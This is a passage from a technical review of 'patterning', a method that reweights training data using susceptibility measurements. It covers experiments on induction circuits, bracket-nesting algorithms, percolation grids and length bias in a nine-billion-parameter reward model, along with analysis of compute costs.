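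They arranged the results in a table called the response matrix and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find its main patterns of variation. The first pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variation in each layer and reflected word boundaries, to which all the heads responded in much the same way. The second accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four independently trained models.

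To steer training, Wang and Murfet use the same kind of table in reverse. Give it one row per observable and one column per training example, and call it χ. If dh is the list of changes to the examples' weights, the observables change by approximately

dμ = χ dh

where the constant nβ is left out. To get a chosen change dμ, we solve for the weights:

dh = χ† dμ

This is the patterning equation, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, a version of division for tables. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many reweightings would produce the same change, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest. If no reweighting can produce the change exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

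Suppose training can end in either of two solutions, A and B, which have equal loss. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Let the observables be the excess loss around each solution, which is proportional to its LLC estimate, and suppose there are only two training examples:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response at A | 2 | 0 |
| Response at B | 0 | 2 |

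To favour A, we want to lower its value by a small amount ε and raise B's by the same amount, so the target is (−ε, +ε). Example 1 affects only A, at a rate of 2, so its weight should change by −ε/2. Example 2 affects only B, also at a rate of 2, so its weight should change by +ε/2. The two changes cancel, so the total weight of the data stays the same.

Real examples usually affect both solutions. If the rows were (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2), the same target would require changes of −10ε and +10ε, twenty times as large, because each example now moves A and B almost equally. The result would also be more sensitive to measurement error. If the true value were 1.95 where the researcher had measured 1.9, the same reweighting would move A and B only half as far as intended. If the rows were identical, no reweighting could separate A from B.

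Wang and colleagues repeat Elliott and Murfet's warning that even a good estimate of the response matrix can have a pseudo-inverse far from that of the true matrix. Ridge regularization, a standard remedy, limits how strongly the calculation amplifies weak differences between rows, but Wang and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

To retrain, they multiply each example's loss by 1 + α × its calculated change, where α sets the strength of the intervention.

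### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet took the second pattern in the response matrix as their target to control when the induction circuit forms. When the target is a single pattern like this one, the patterning equation reduces to weighting each token according to its score on the matching pattern in the data.

Tokens with strongly negative scores tended to be the predictable parts of repeated sequences. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and left the loss on tokens with positive scores unchanged, with a gradual transition in between. They trained four models at each setting. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps and repeated it for up to 20,000 steps.

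With a weight of 0, the models formed almost no induction heads. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and ended up stronger, as measured by how reliably they attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while models with normal weights typically had one and sometimes two.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify the data behind a known circuit, but weaker evidence that they are needed to do so. An engineer who knows about induction could write a short program that finds repeated pairs of tokens and upweights them. Baker and colleagues define induction patterns by such a rule to interpret their results. None of the four settings used that rule to choose the weights, so the experiment can't show whether susceptibility scores are a better way to choose tokens than the rule.

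The most important result for training practice is in an appendix, where Wang and Murfet compared one model from each setting on the original data. The model with normal weights had the lowest test loss. The model with a weight of 0 had the highest, which makes sense because repeated sequences are common and useful to predict. But the two models that formed the circuit early also did worse than the model with normal weights. The model with a weight of 2 fell behind around the time the circuit normally forms, and the model with a weight of 4 fell behind earlier.

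Forming a useful circuit sooner therefore did not make training more efficient. This isn't surprising, since the unweighted model was trained on exactly the mixture used to test it. A weight of 4 makes an error on a repeated sequence count four times as much as an error elsewhere, so the weighted model loses some accuracy on other text.

A fairer test of efficiency would upweight these tokens only until the circuit forms, then restore their normal weights. If the model then reached a given loss in fewer steps, the early circuit would have saved compute. Wang and Murfet suggest that brief upweighting might be enough to establish a structure, but in this experiment they kept the token weights fixed throughout training.

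### A case where the chosen data sped up learning

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, from November 2026, provides more encouraging evidence for spillover. The task comes from percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random materials. Each training example is a 16-by-16 grid of occupied and empty sites, with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learns to generate such grids one site at a time.

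The researchers could vary the density of the grids, the probability that a site is occupied before they discard grids without a path. They wanted to know which densities help the model learn most about forming paths. They couldn't determine this from the susceptibility of the overall loss, because it mainly reflected how well the model's predictions matched the average density of its training data.

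They then isolated the critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. These sites contributed positively to the susceptibility at every density they tested, and contributed more at lower densities. They took this to mean that sparser grids make it easier for the model to improve by learning about paths.

Retraining confirmed the prediction. Models trained on a mixture tilted towards sparse grids learned to generate connected paths faster than models trained on the original mixture, and a tilt towards dense grids slowed learning. The team also tried three simpler signals, which were the loss at each density, the size of its gradient, and how well that gradient aligned with the gradient at the critical sites. None identified the right data as clearly as susceptibilities did, though gradient alignment showed a somewhat similar pattern.

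Here, using the measurement to choose data sped up learning of a chosen skill, and it did better than signals that are easier to compute. However, the useful signal appeared only after the researchers used their knowledge of the problem to pick out the critical sites. A physicist might also have guessed the answer, since a sparse grid probably leaves fewer alternative routes and so forces more of the sites along the path. The researchers tested only synthetic systems and didn't study systematically how the sampler's settings affect the results.

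Each experiment rewarded models for one skill that the researchers had chosen. A company training a general language model cares about many skills, and the test losses in the induction experiment suggest that improving one can worsen others.

### Choosing between two algorithms

In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet try to control which of two algorithms a network learns. The network takes a string of up to 40 round brackets and predicts whether they are correctly nested. It could learn to check the nesting, or only to check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second check but not the first.

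The training data leave out all strings on which the two rules disagree, so either rule gives perfect training accuracy. To see which one a network has learned, the researchers test it on the strings they left out, all of which it should reject. The score on this out-of-distribution test is close to 1 for a network that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that only counts.

Wang and Murfet started with 30 networks from an earlier study, some of which checked nesting while others counted. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings and averaged them separately over the three best and the three worst networks on the out-of-distribution test. They then looked for the strings where the two averages differed most. If the two rows of the response matrix are about equally long and unrelated to each other, the patterning equation changes each string's weight in proportion to this difference.

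Two kinds of string stood out:

- *Almost nested* strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))".
- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and tend to have more closing than opening brackets at most points along the way, as in "))()()".

The first kind seemed to raise the LLC of the nesting solution, and the second kind seemed to raise the LLC of the counting solution. The researchers wrote programs to generate more strings of each kind and used these strings to replace other incorrect strings in the training data. They then trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets.

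| Training data | Expected effect | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | More counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | More nesting | 0.497 |

With more almost nested strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned to count brackets instead of checking that they were correctly nested. These strings go wrong only at the very end, where counting also catches the error, so training on them does little to favor tracking the order of the brackets.

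Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, so a developer who looked only at training accuracy would see no difference between the networks. But the added strings changed how the networks behaved on unseen inputs. Patterning appeals to safety researchers mainly because it offers this kind of control, which ordinary data selection could easily miss.

But Wang and Murfet had an advantage that few developers would have, because they began with trained examples of both solutions and a test to distinguish them. A developer who suspects that their only model has learned the wrong rule can't measure the other row of the table, which requires a second model. Wang and Murfet also examined the most extreme strings, described by eye what these had in common, and generated more that fitted the description, rather than simply applying the weights from the equation. For the almost equal group,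 they set aside some of the most extreme strings because those were harder to interpret.

### Right result, wrong mechanism

To check the mechanism, Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on all three datasets. As the theory predicted, the almost nested strings raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and hardly changed the LLC of networks that count.

The almost equal strings should have raised the LLC of the counting networks, but the LLC fell in both groups, and it fell much further in the nesting networks. The shift still favoured nesting because the posterior depends on the difference between the two LLCs.

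Retraining alone would have looked like a success, because out-of-distribution accuracy rose as predicted. Only the second set of measurements showed that one predicted change had the wrong sign. If the LLC had fallen further in the counting networks, the same intervention would have pushed training towards the wrong algorithm. A developer who relies on patterning should measure the LLCs again on the modified data before a full training run, and should still expect some results to differ from the predictions.

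Wang and Murfet suggest that the discrepancy may come from the size of the change. In 100,000 randomly generated strings, only about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. The first modified dataset contained 36,600 additional almost nested strings. The second left out about two thirds of the original incorrect strings. A formula for small shifts can't be expected to describe changes this large accurately.

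### Small shifts and large ones

The toy model shows how badly a small-shift formula can fail. Suppose the new examples, which call for a multiplier of 4, have inputs ten times as large as the old ones. Their squared errors then count a hundred times as much, and the susceptibility implies that each per cent of new data raises the average of u + v by 1. The actual average rises less:

| Share of new data | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
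|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.92 |

The average can never rise by more than 1, because 4 is the best multiplier even when all the data are new. The formula predicts the correct direction throughout, but at 10% it overestimates the effect more than tenfold.

Practical interventions are usually large. In the later experiment on a nine-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues requested shifts in loss about as large as the losses themselves. Some training examples got negative weights, which the formula allows but ordinary training can't use directly. Wang and colleagues say that at this strength the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that they found by experiment that this direction is useful. They chose the strength by trial and error.

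Side effects are a second problem. In the induction experiment, setting the weight of the selected tokens to 0 also changed how the model responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The patterning equation controls only the observables in the table, so any property the researcher hasn't listed can change. Adding observables protects more properties, but it can also require larger changes to the data, as in the example with two nearly identical rows.

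Wang and Murfet also intervened only once, before training began. They measured susceptibilities around models that had already been trained and used the results to choose data for new networks starting from random parameters. The derivation doesn't guarantee that this will work, because it describes how the posterior responds near one checkpoint. A network that has just started training is far from that checkpoint and may never reach it. Wang and Murfet would eventually like to adjust the data as training proceeds. They could then measure the network they are steering, but they would have to repeat the measurements during the run.

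### What happens when training continues?

A susceptibility predicts how an average over nearby parameter settings would change, but an engineer wants to know how the training run itself would change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, November 2026) measures changes in the training run directly, though by disturbing the optimizer instead of the data.

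The networks are small transformers that learn addition modulo 97. From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong continued training in two branches. One was a control. In the other, Truong tripled the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, for 200 steps and then restored it. Both branches used the same batches in the same order, so any difference between them came from the change in weight decay. Truong ran the experiment three times per checkpoint, with different batches each time, and compared the branches' test losses.

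After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation in the response, and the randomness of continued training for 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. A checkpoint therefore has a characteristic response to this disturbance, but random differences in later training increasingly obscure it.

Truong then asked whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients could predict its response. Within a training run, they helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than that run's average, beyond what could be predicted from the loss and the size of the weights.

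Comparisons between runs were less successful. Truong used the measurements to match each checkpoint with one from a separate run that should respond in the same way. Adding the measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the part of the measurements that loss and weight size couldn't explain, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well. The improvement could easily have come from giving the matching program more variables. There may still be a weak real signal, because the test could reliably detect only signals several times stronger than the one Truong measured.

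Patterning depends on results transferring between runs, because researchers measure one model and then train another. Truong's result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that patterning fails. None of the 15 measurements was an LLC or a susceptibility, and the study covers one small task and one kind of disturbance. Wang and Murfet's induction experiment is more direct evidence about transfer, since weights calculated from one model had the predicted effect in new models with different random seeds.

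Truong points out that researchers studying susceptibilities have not examined how reproducible the response is when training continues. They could test this with the paired-branch design by starting from one checkpoint, training one branch on slightly reweighted data and the other on the original data, and comparing the difference between the branches after a few hundred steps with the change that the susceptibilities predict. By repeating this with larger shifts and longer runs, they could find out how far the prediction holds and how often a developer would have to remeasure the susceptibilities to steer a run in progress.

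## What did the first use on a nine-billion-parameter model achieve?

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used patterning to correct a reward model, a network that scores other language models' answers. The model had nine billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the one in the induction experiment. It gave high scores to long, heavily formatted answers. Patterning made it depend much less on style but did not make it noticeably better at telling good answers from bad ones.

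### Why reward models favour long answers

Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher, and developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

The loss on a pair depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the chosen answer is ahead by f, the model assigns that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected answer is ahead by 2.

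*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three sets of such comparisons. The longer answer was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. This imbalance is mild, but reward models trained on the data exaggerated it. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. Even after training, the models' predictions were uncertain for most training pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length, which is easier to learn from such data than quality is.

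Balancing the data by length didn't reliably help. In one dataset it removed the correlation, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In another, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

Reward models can also be biased towards formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes reward models that favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and shows that they can develop a strong preference even when less than 1% of their training data is biased. An assistant trained on such scores will learn to raise them by adding bullet points, since this is easier than improving the answer.

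### Turning a benchmark into data weights

The team measured the bias with a benchmark called *RM-Bench* (2024). It has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, maths and safety, and both the correct and the incorrect answers come in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine pairings, in three groups:

- *Easy*: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- *Normal*: both answers have the same style.
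- *Hard*: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as a reward model on the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. They dropped 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two answers identical, leaving 74,508. The trained model was right on 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs, where style favored the wrong answer and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

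They then ran SGLD around this checkpoint and kept 400 nearby parameter settings. They used the losses at these settings to estimate a table of susceptibilities. The table has a row for the average loss on each of the three RM-Bench groups and a column for each of the 74,508 training pairs.

The target was (+2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The loss on Easy was meant to rise because a model that gets Easy pairs right because of their length has to get some of them wrong when it stops relying on length. The patterning equation converted the target into one weight per training pair. The weights averaged 0.97, with about two thirds of them between 0.4 and 1.5.

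About 5% of the weights were negative. If training used them directly, the model could keep lowering its total loss by getting those pairs more and more wrong, because the loss on a pair has no upper limit. To avoid this, the team swapped the labels, so that the rejected answer became the chosen one, and dropped the minus sign. The swap pushes the scores in the intended direction, but with a different strength. If the originally chosen answer is ahead by 2, for example, the push is about seven times as strong as it would be under the equation. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a principled replacement.

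Finally, they trained Gemma 2 9B again from the start on the reweighted pairs, with five random seeds.

### Two targets and their trade-offs

The team also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each of the three groups in each of five subjects (they split safety into two). The aim was to raise the Easy loss, keep the Normal loss unchanged and lower the Hard loss in every subject. Under this target, 18% of the training pairs had their labels swapped.

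| Accuracy (%) | Before | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 (−14.0) | 82.0 (−5.6) |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 (−1.5) | 71.2 (+0.6) |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 (+14.2) | 52.6 (+10.2) |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 (−0.4) | 68.6 (+1.7) |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 (−1.4) | 73.1 (−4.3) |

With the three-loss target, the gain on Hard and the loss on Easy almost cancelled out. Most of the change came from chat, where Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. On code, it barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%.

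The fifteen-loss target raised accuracy on Hard by less but also lowered it on Easy by much less, so overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose. But it did worse on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose questions weren't used to calculate the weights. Improving on the benchmark that defined the target while declining more on another looks a lot like overfitting.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both as the source of the target and as a test, and they looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing targets and strengths. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is a clean test.

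A gentler setting from the same search, reported only in an appendix, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. With a target of (+4, −1, −2) and less than half the strength, Hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 6.8. Overall accuracy and the RewardBench 2 score both stayed within about one standard error of their starting values.

### A collapse on harmless questions

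The three-loss target reduced accuracy most on one of the safety subsets, where the prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct answer to these prompts is to help. On this subset's Easy pairs, where a long helpful answer is paired with a short refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because patterning attaches a weight to each training pair, the team could look for the cause in the data. They searched for pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal and the chosen answer is more than twice as long. They found 2,112, less than 3% of the data. In one, the prompt is a request for a passage of fiction about putting out a campfire, and the rejected answer is a refusal to describe how to smother one.

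These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. About 580 of them had negative weights, so the swap taught the model that refusing was the better answer. Length explains a good part of the low average, but not all of it, because pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal averaged 0.56.

To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. The fall on the Easy pairs shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, so this small class of data had caused about two thirds of the fall. Accuracy on the Hard pairs still rose by 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. Overall RM-Bench accuracy was about 68.1%, 1.3 points above the original model's.

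That arguably makes the repaired version the best one. It is also the paper's strongest evidence that the weights are useful for more than retraining, because a developer can trace a side effect to particular data, make a prediction and check it. But the repair relied on a hand-written search pattern for refusals, and the team only knew to look for the problem because RM-Bench happens to include a test for excessive refusal.

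### Would something simpler have worked?

The closest alternative changes the model's internal activity instead of its data. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown and one without. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the ten features that responded most reliably to the Markdown, then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. The method requires no retraining. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs.

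Wang and colleagues compare their gain of 14.2 points with SteerRM's best main result, 10.3, and with 13.2 from a variant that used RM-Bench samples to find the features. Sun and colleagues reported larger gains than these, although Wang and colleagues call 13.2 the strongest reported. The larger gains came from taking features identified on one reward model and suppressing them in another. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points on one model, with overall accuracy up by 0.6, and by 28.4 on another, with overall accuracy down by 6.5. Nobody has tried both methods on the same nine-billion-parameter model, so it is hard to say more than that their gains are in the same range.

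A gain on Hard means little by itself, because a fix can produce one by giving the model the opposite bias. This happened on one model when Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder fix, subtracting the average difference between the model's activity on formatted and on plain answers. Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%.

Wang and colleagues tried an even simpler method in a single run, reweighting the training pairs by length. The longer a pair's chosen answer was compared with the rejected one, the less weight the pair received. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4, far worse than with patterning.

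This control is weak evidence, because its weights were far more extreme than those from patterning. Under the paper's formula, a pair whose length difference was one standard deviation above average got a weight of about −1.5, and a pair one standard deviation below average got 3.4. A length rule with moderate weights might have done much better, as the team acknowledges. The experiment rules out one extreme version of the rule, whereas an engineer would start with a mild version and tune it.

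Some evidence suggests that patterning used more than length. The correlation between its weights and the difference in word count was only −0.23 for the three-loss target and was close to zero for the fifteen-loss target. Formatting hardly seemed to matter, since among pairs of similar length, the three-loss weights had almost no relation to bullet points, headers or numbered lists.

### Better judgement or different mistakes?

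A reward model may make mistakes because it can't tell which answer is correct or because it is swayed by style. Both answers in a Normal pair have the same style, so these pairs test only whether the model can tell which is correct. Accuracy on them fell by 1.5 points with the three-loss target and rose by 0.6 with the fifteen-loss target, a change barely larger than its standard error.

What about the overall gain of 1.7 points? A simple calculation suggests that most of it needs no improvement in judgement. Suppose the correct answer's lead in score, when the styles match, follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and suppose a more elaborate style adds a bonus to the score. If we only shrink the bonus, we get:

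| Style bonus | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 88% | 69% | 43% | 66.8% |
| 0.43 | 82% | 69% | 53% | 68.1% |

The first row is close to the original reward model, and the second is close to the result of the fifteen-loss target. Reducing the bias gains more on Hard pairs than it loses on Easy ones, so the average rises by 1.3 points even though the model is no better at recognizing a correct answer.

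The weights are consistent with this. According to the team's measurements, giving more weight to magpie_ultra, a collection of 22,624 pairs in the Skywork data, would lower 13 of the 15 losses. Patterning gave it less weight because it helps more on Easy pairs than on Hard ones. Reducing its weight suits the target but is a poor choice for general ability.

So the experiment mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The best sign of a net improvement is in chat, where Normal accuracy rose by 4.5 points with the fifteen-loss target. But this subset has only 129 prompts, and the decline on RewardBench 2 is evidence against a general improvement.

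For comparison, a real gain in ability raises scores in all three groups. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a later set of 26 million pairs, curated by the team that made the Skywork data. Wang and colleagues list the scores of an eight-billion-parameter model trained on it: 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. This took about 350 times as much data, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how much room there was for improvement.

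The trade-off may still be worthwhile. Training pushes an assistant toward whatever the reward model overrates, and a consistent bias toward long answers is easier to exploit than scattered mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant on the corrected scores, so whether patterning helps in such training is unknown.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. In an experiment, they penalized length while training a small assistant. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

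A high score on Hard pairs doesn't rule out other biases either. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### Do the weights work on other models?

The most promising result for training practice is that other models could use the same data weights. Wang and colleagues used the weights they had calculated on Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without measuring any new susceptibilities. The table gives each model's change in points compared with the same model trained on unweighted data.

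| Model and target | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, three-loss | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fifteen-loss | −9.3 | −2.0 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, three-loss | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fifteen-loss | −1.1 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-loss | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
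| Llama 3.1 8B, fifteen-loss | −3.9 | −2.1 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

Within the Gemma family, the three-loss weights worked about as well as on the original model. The side effects transferred too, and RewardBench 2 scores fell in every row. On Llama, the gains on Hard pairs were less than two standard errors from zero.

The weak result on Llama is a little surprising. If the weights mainly recorded obvious facts about the data, such as which answers are long, they should have worked on any model. Either they contain something specific to Gemma, or the training setup explains the difference, since the Llama model used a learning rate five times as high. SteerRM, which suppresses features inside the model it corrects, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points on a Llama-based reward model. On a Gemma 2 2B reward model, it raised accuracy by only 5.7 points, much less than the transferred weights did.

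This looks similar to the transfer of learning rates under muP, though there are important differences. In both cases, someone does a compute-heavy search once and applies the result to another model without repeating the search.

muP comes with a theory that explains why its settings should transfer. Patterning has no such theory, so each new pair of models is an experiment. The range is also much smaller: a factor of three from 9 to 27 billion parameters, compared with more than 160 in Yang and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment. The obvious next test is to calculate weights on the 2B model and apply them to the 27B one. It would also help to calculate weights on the 27B model itself, to see how much the borrowed ones give away.

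A learning rate is also a single number that applies to any text the model trains on next, whereas patterning produces 74,508 numbers, each specific to one pair in one dataset and to one target. A developer who adds data or changes the target has to recalculate at least some of them. Recalculating for a new target takes almost no compute if the data and benchmark losses stay the same, because the developer can reuse the existing susceptibilities. Adding data means running the sampler again.

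The largest difference from muP is that the team carried over a trade-off. Engineers using muP carry over the setting that gives the lowest loss, and the large model trains better as a result.

### The target can be anything

Wang and colleagues write that their procedure applies to any bias a benchmark can measure, but the mathematics is more general. The patterning equation takes a list of observables and a list of desired changes, and it doesn't distinguish correcting a bias from improving an ability. If we reverse every sign in the three-loss target, each weight moves to the other side of 1, and retraining should strengthen the model's bias toward long answers. If we replace the RM-Bench losses with losses on programming problems and set the target to lower them all, the same code will produce weights meant to improve programming.

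Patterning therefore works the same way whatever the target, so it would be hard to share the method for debiasing while withholding it for capabilities. This experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would work as well for capabilities. In the fifteen-loss target, the team pushed harder on code than on any other subject, but Hard accuracy on code rose by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2, and Normal accuracy stayed at 52%, about chance.

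Reweighting can only emphasize what the model can already learn from the data. The Skywork pairs may contain little that distinguishes working code from broken code, or a model of this size may not be able to learn the difference from them. In either case, no reweighting would help. Targeting a capability is more likely to work when the data contain the skill but the mixture gives it too little weight, as in the percolation experiment. Such cases are more likely in the huge text collections used for pretraining than in 74,508 comparisons of chat answers.

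## What would steering a large training run cost, and what do cheaper methods offer?

Using patterning to score all the text in a pretraining collection would take far more compute than the training run. Scoring a small sample is feasible, and so is scoring the much smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining. Even in those cases, older methods are alternatives that need far less compute.

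### Counting forward passes

Wang and Murfet count compute in forward passes. A forward pass runs the model once over one context, which for their language model is a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens. Training on a context costs about three forward passes, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to find the gradient. They give these figures for the three-million-parameter model:

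| Task | Forward passes | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 15 million | 1 |
| Measure susceptibilities at one checkpoint | 40 million | about 3 times |
| Score text for the induction experiment | 7.7 billion | about 500 times |

We can rebuild the first and last figures from the settings. Hoogland and colleagues trained the original model for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 contexts. That makes 5 million contexts, or 15 million forward passes. For the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet scored enough text for about 4,000 steps, or 400,000 contexts. They ran four separate sampling chains with 300 draws each, and did this for each of the model's 16 attention heads:

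400,000 × 4 × 300 × 16 = 7.68 billion

Scoring each context therefore took 19,200 forward passes, 6,400 times the three needed to train on it. Scoring only 8% of the text kept the total compute to that of about 500 training runs.

Nearly all this compute goes into calculating losses, since each step of the sampler itself needs only a small batch.

### Does the cost shrink as models grow?

Wang and Murfet argue that the compute their method needs grows more slowly than the compute needed for training. In compute-optimal training, a model ten times larger also trains on ten times as much text, so training takes a hundred times the compute, while measuring a fixed number of contexts takes only ten times as much.

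This is correct, but the benefit depends on the length of the training run. Forty million forward passes cost as much as training the same model on about 14 billion tokens, whatever its size. For three possible runs, that gives:

| Model and amount of text | Training tokens | Cost of one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 20 billion | 68% of the run |
| 1 billion parameters, 1,040 tokens each | 1.04 trillion | 1.3% |
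| 70 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 1.4 trillion | 1.0% |

The second row is closest to how developers now train small models, but its estimate is still for measuring only 16 heads. Pythia-1B has 128, and measuring them all would raise the compute needed to about 10% of the run's total. Wang and Murfet say they can leave out many heads and still get similar results.

A measurement of this size covers only about 2,000 contexts, if the sampler settings match those in the induction experiment. That is enough to study a checkpoint, but patterning requires a weight for every piece of text it adjusts. Scoring a fixed share of the training text takes the same multiple of the training compute at any model size. At 6,400 times the training compute per context, scoring 1% of the text takes as much compute as 64 training runs.

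LLC estimation scales much better. For each estimate, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps on batches of 100 contexts, which is as much work as 4,000 steps of training, or 8% of their short run. They made estimates at so many checkpoints that the estimation took more than 30 times as many GPU-hours as the training. But if the same settings worked on a larger model, each estimate would take only as much compute as training on 410 million tokens. A hundred estimates would add about 4% to the compute for a run of a trillion tokens.

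That might be an acceptable price for monitoring. However, the LLC by itself doesn't tell the developer which data to change.

### The bill for the nine-billion-parameter model

In the reward model experiment, Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 B200 GPU-hours to estimate the susceptibilities. At an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $10,000. Each new target then required another full training run.

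Their observables were benchmark losses, so they could vary all the heads together instead of sampling each one separately. They took 100 draws from each of four chains and calculated the loss on all 74,508 training pairs at each draw, or about 30 million forward passes. One epoch of training, a single pass through the data, takes about 224,000. The measurement therefore took roughly as much compute as 133 one-epoch training runs.

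With that much compute, the team could have retrained the reward model more than a hundred times on different mixtures of the datasets that make up Skywork. Such a search would measure the effects of large changes directly. But it could not find a separate weight for each of the 74,508 pairs, and it would have identified the refusal pairs behind the collapse on harmless questions only if someone had already grouped them together.

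If a pair averages 2,000 tokens, the measurement used about 0.2% of the compute needed to pretrain a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,040 tokens per parameter. A company that has already paid for pretraining could easily afford that much compute to fix a serious fault. Patterning is therefore more practical for the small datasets that shape a model's behaviour after pretraining than for pretraining itself.

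### Ways to score less data

If a developer used 5% of a pretraining run's compute to estimate susceptibilities, with 400 draws per context as in the reward model experiment, they could score about 0.04% of the text. They would have to get weights for the rest another way.

Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. The developer would train it on the scored sample. A predictor with 1% of the main model's parameters could process the whole collection with about 0.3% of the compute used for the training run. Similar methods already exist for simpler measures of a text's value. For example, *MATES* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a "data influence model" to choose pretraining text.

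Whether this works depends on how well susceptibilities can be predicted from the text alone. A small predictor might learn only obvious features, such as length, and miss whatever makes the measurement more useful than a simple rule. The right weights may also change during training, and the developer would then have to score new samples and update the predictor.

Their second suggestion is to intervene only briefly, until the desired structure has begun to form. They expect structures to form on a roughly logarithmic timescale, with each stage lasting longer than the one before, so that early interventions can be short. But scoring even 1% of a run's text at 400 draws takes more compute than the whole run, and the heads of the induction circuit took about a fifth of the small model's training to form.

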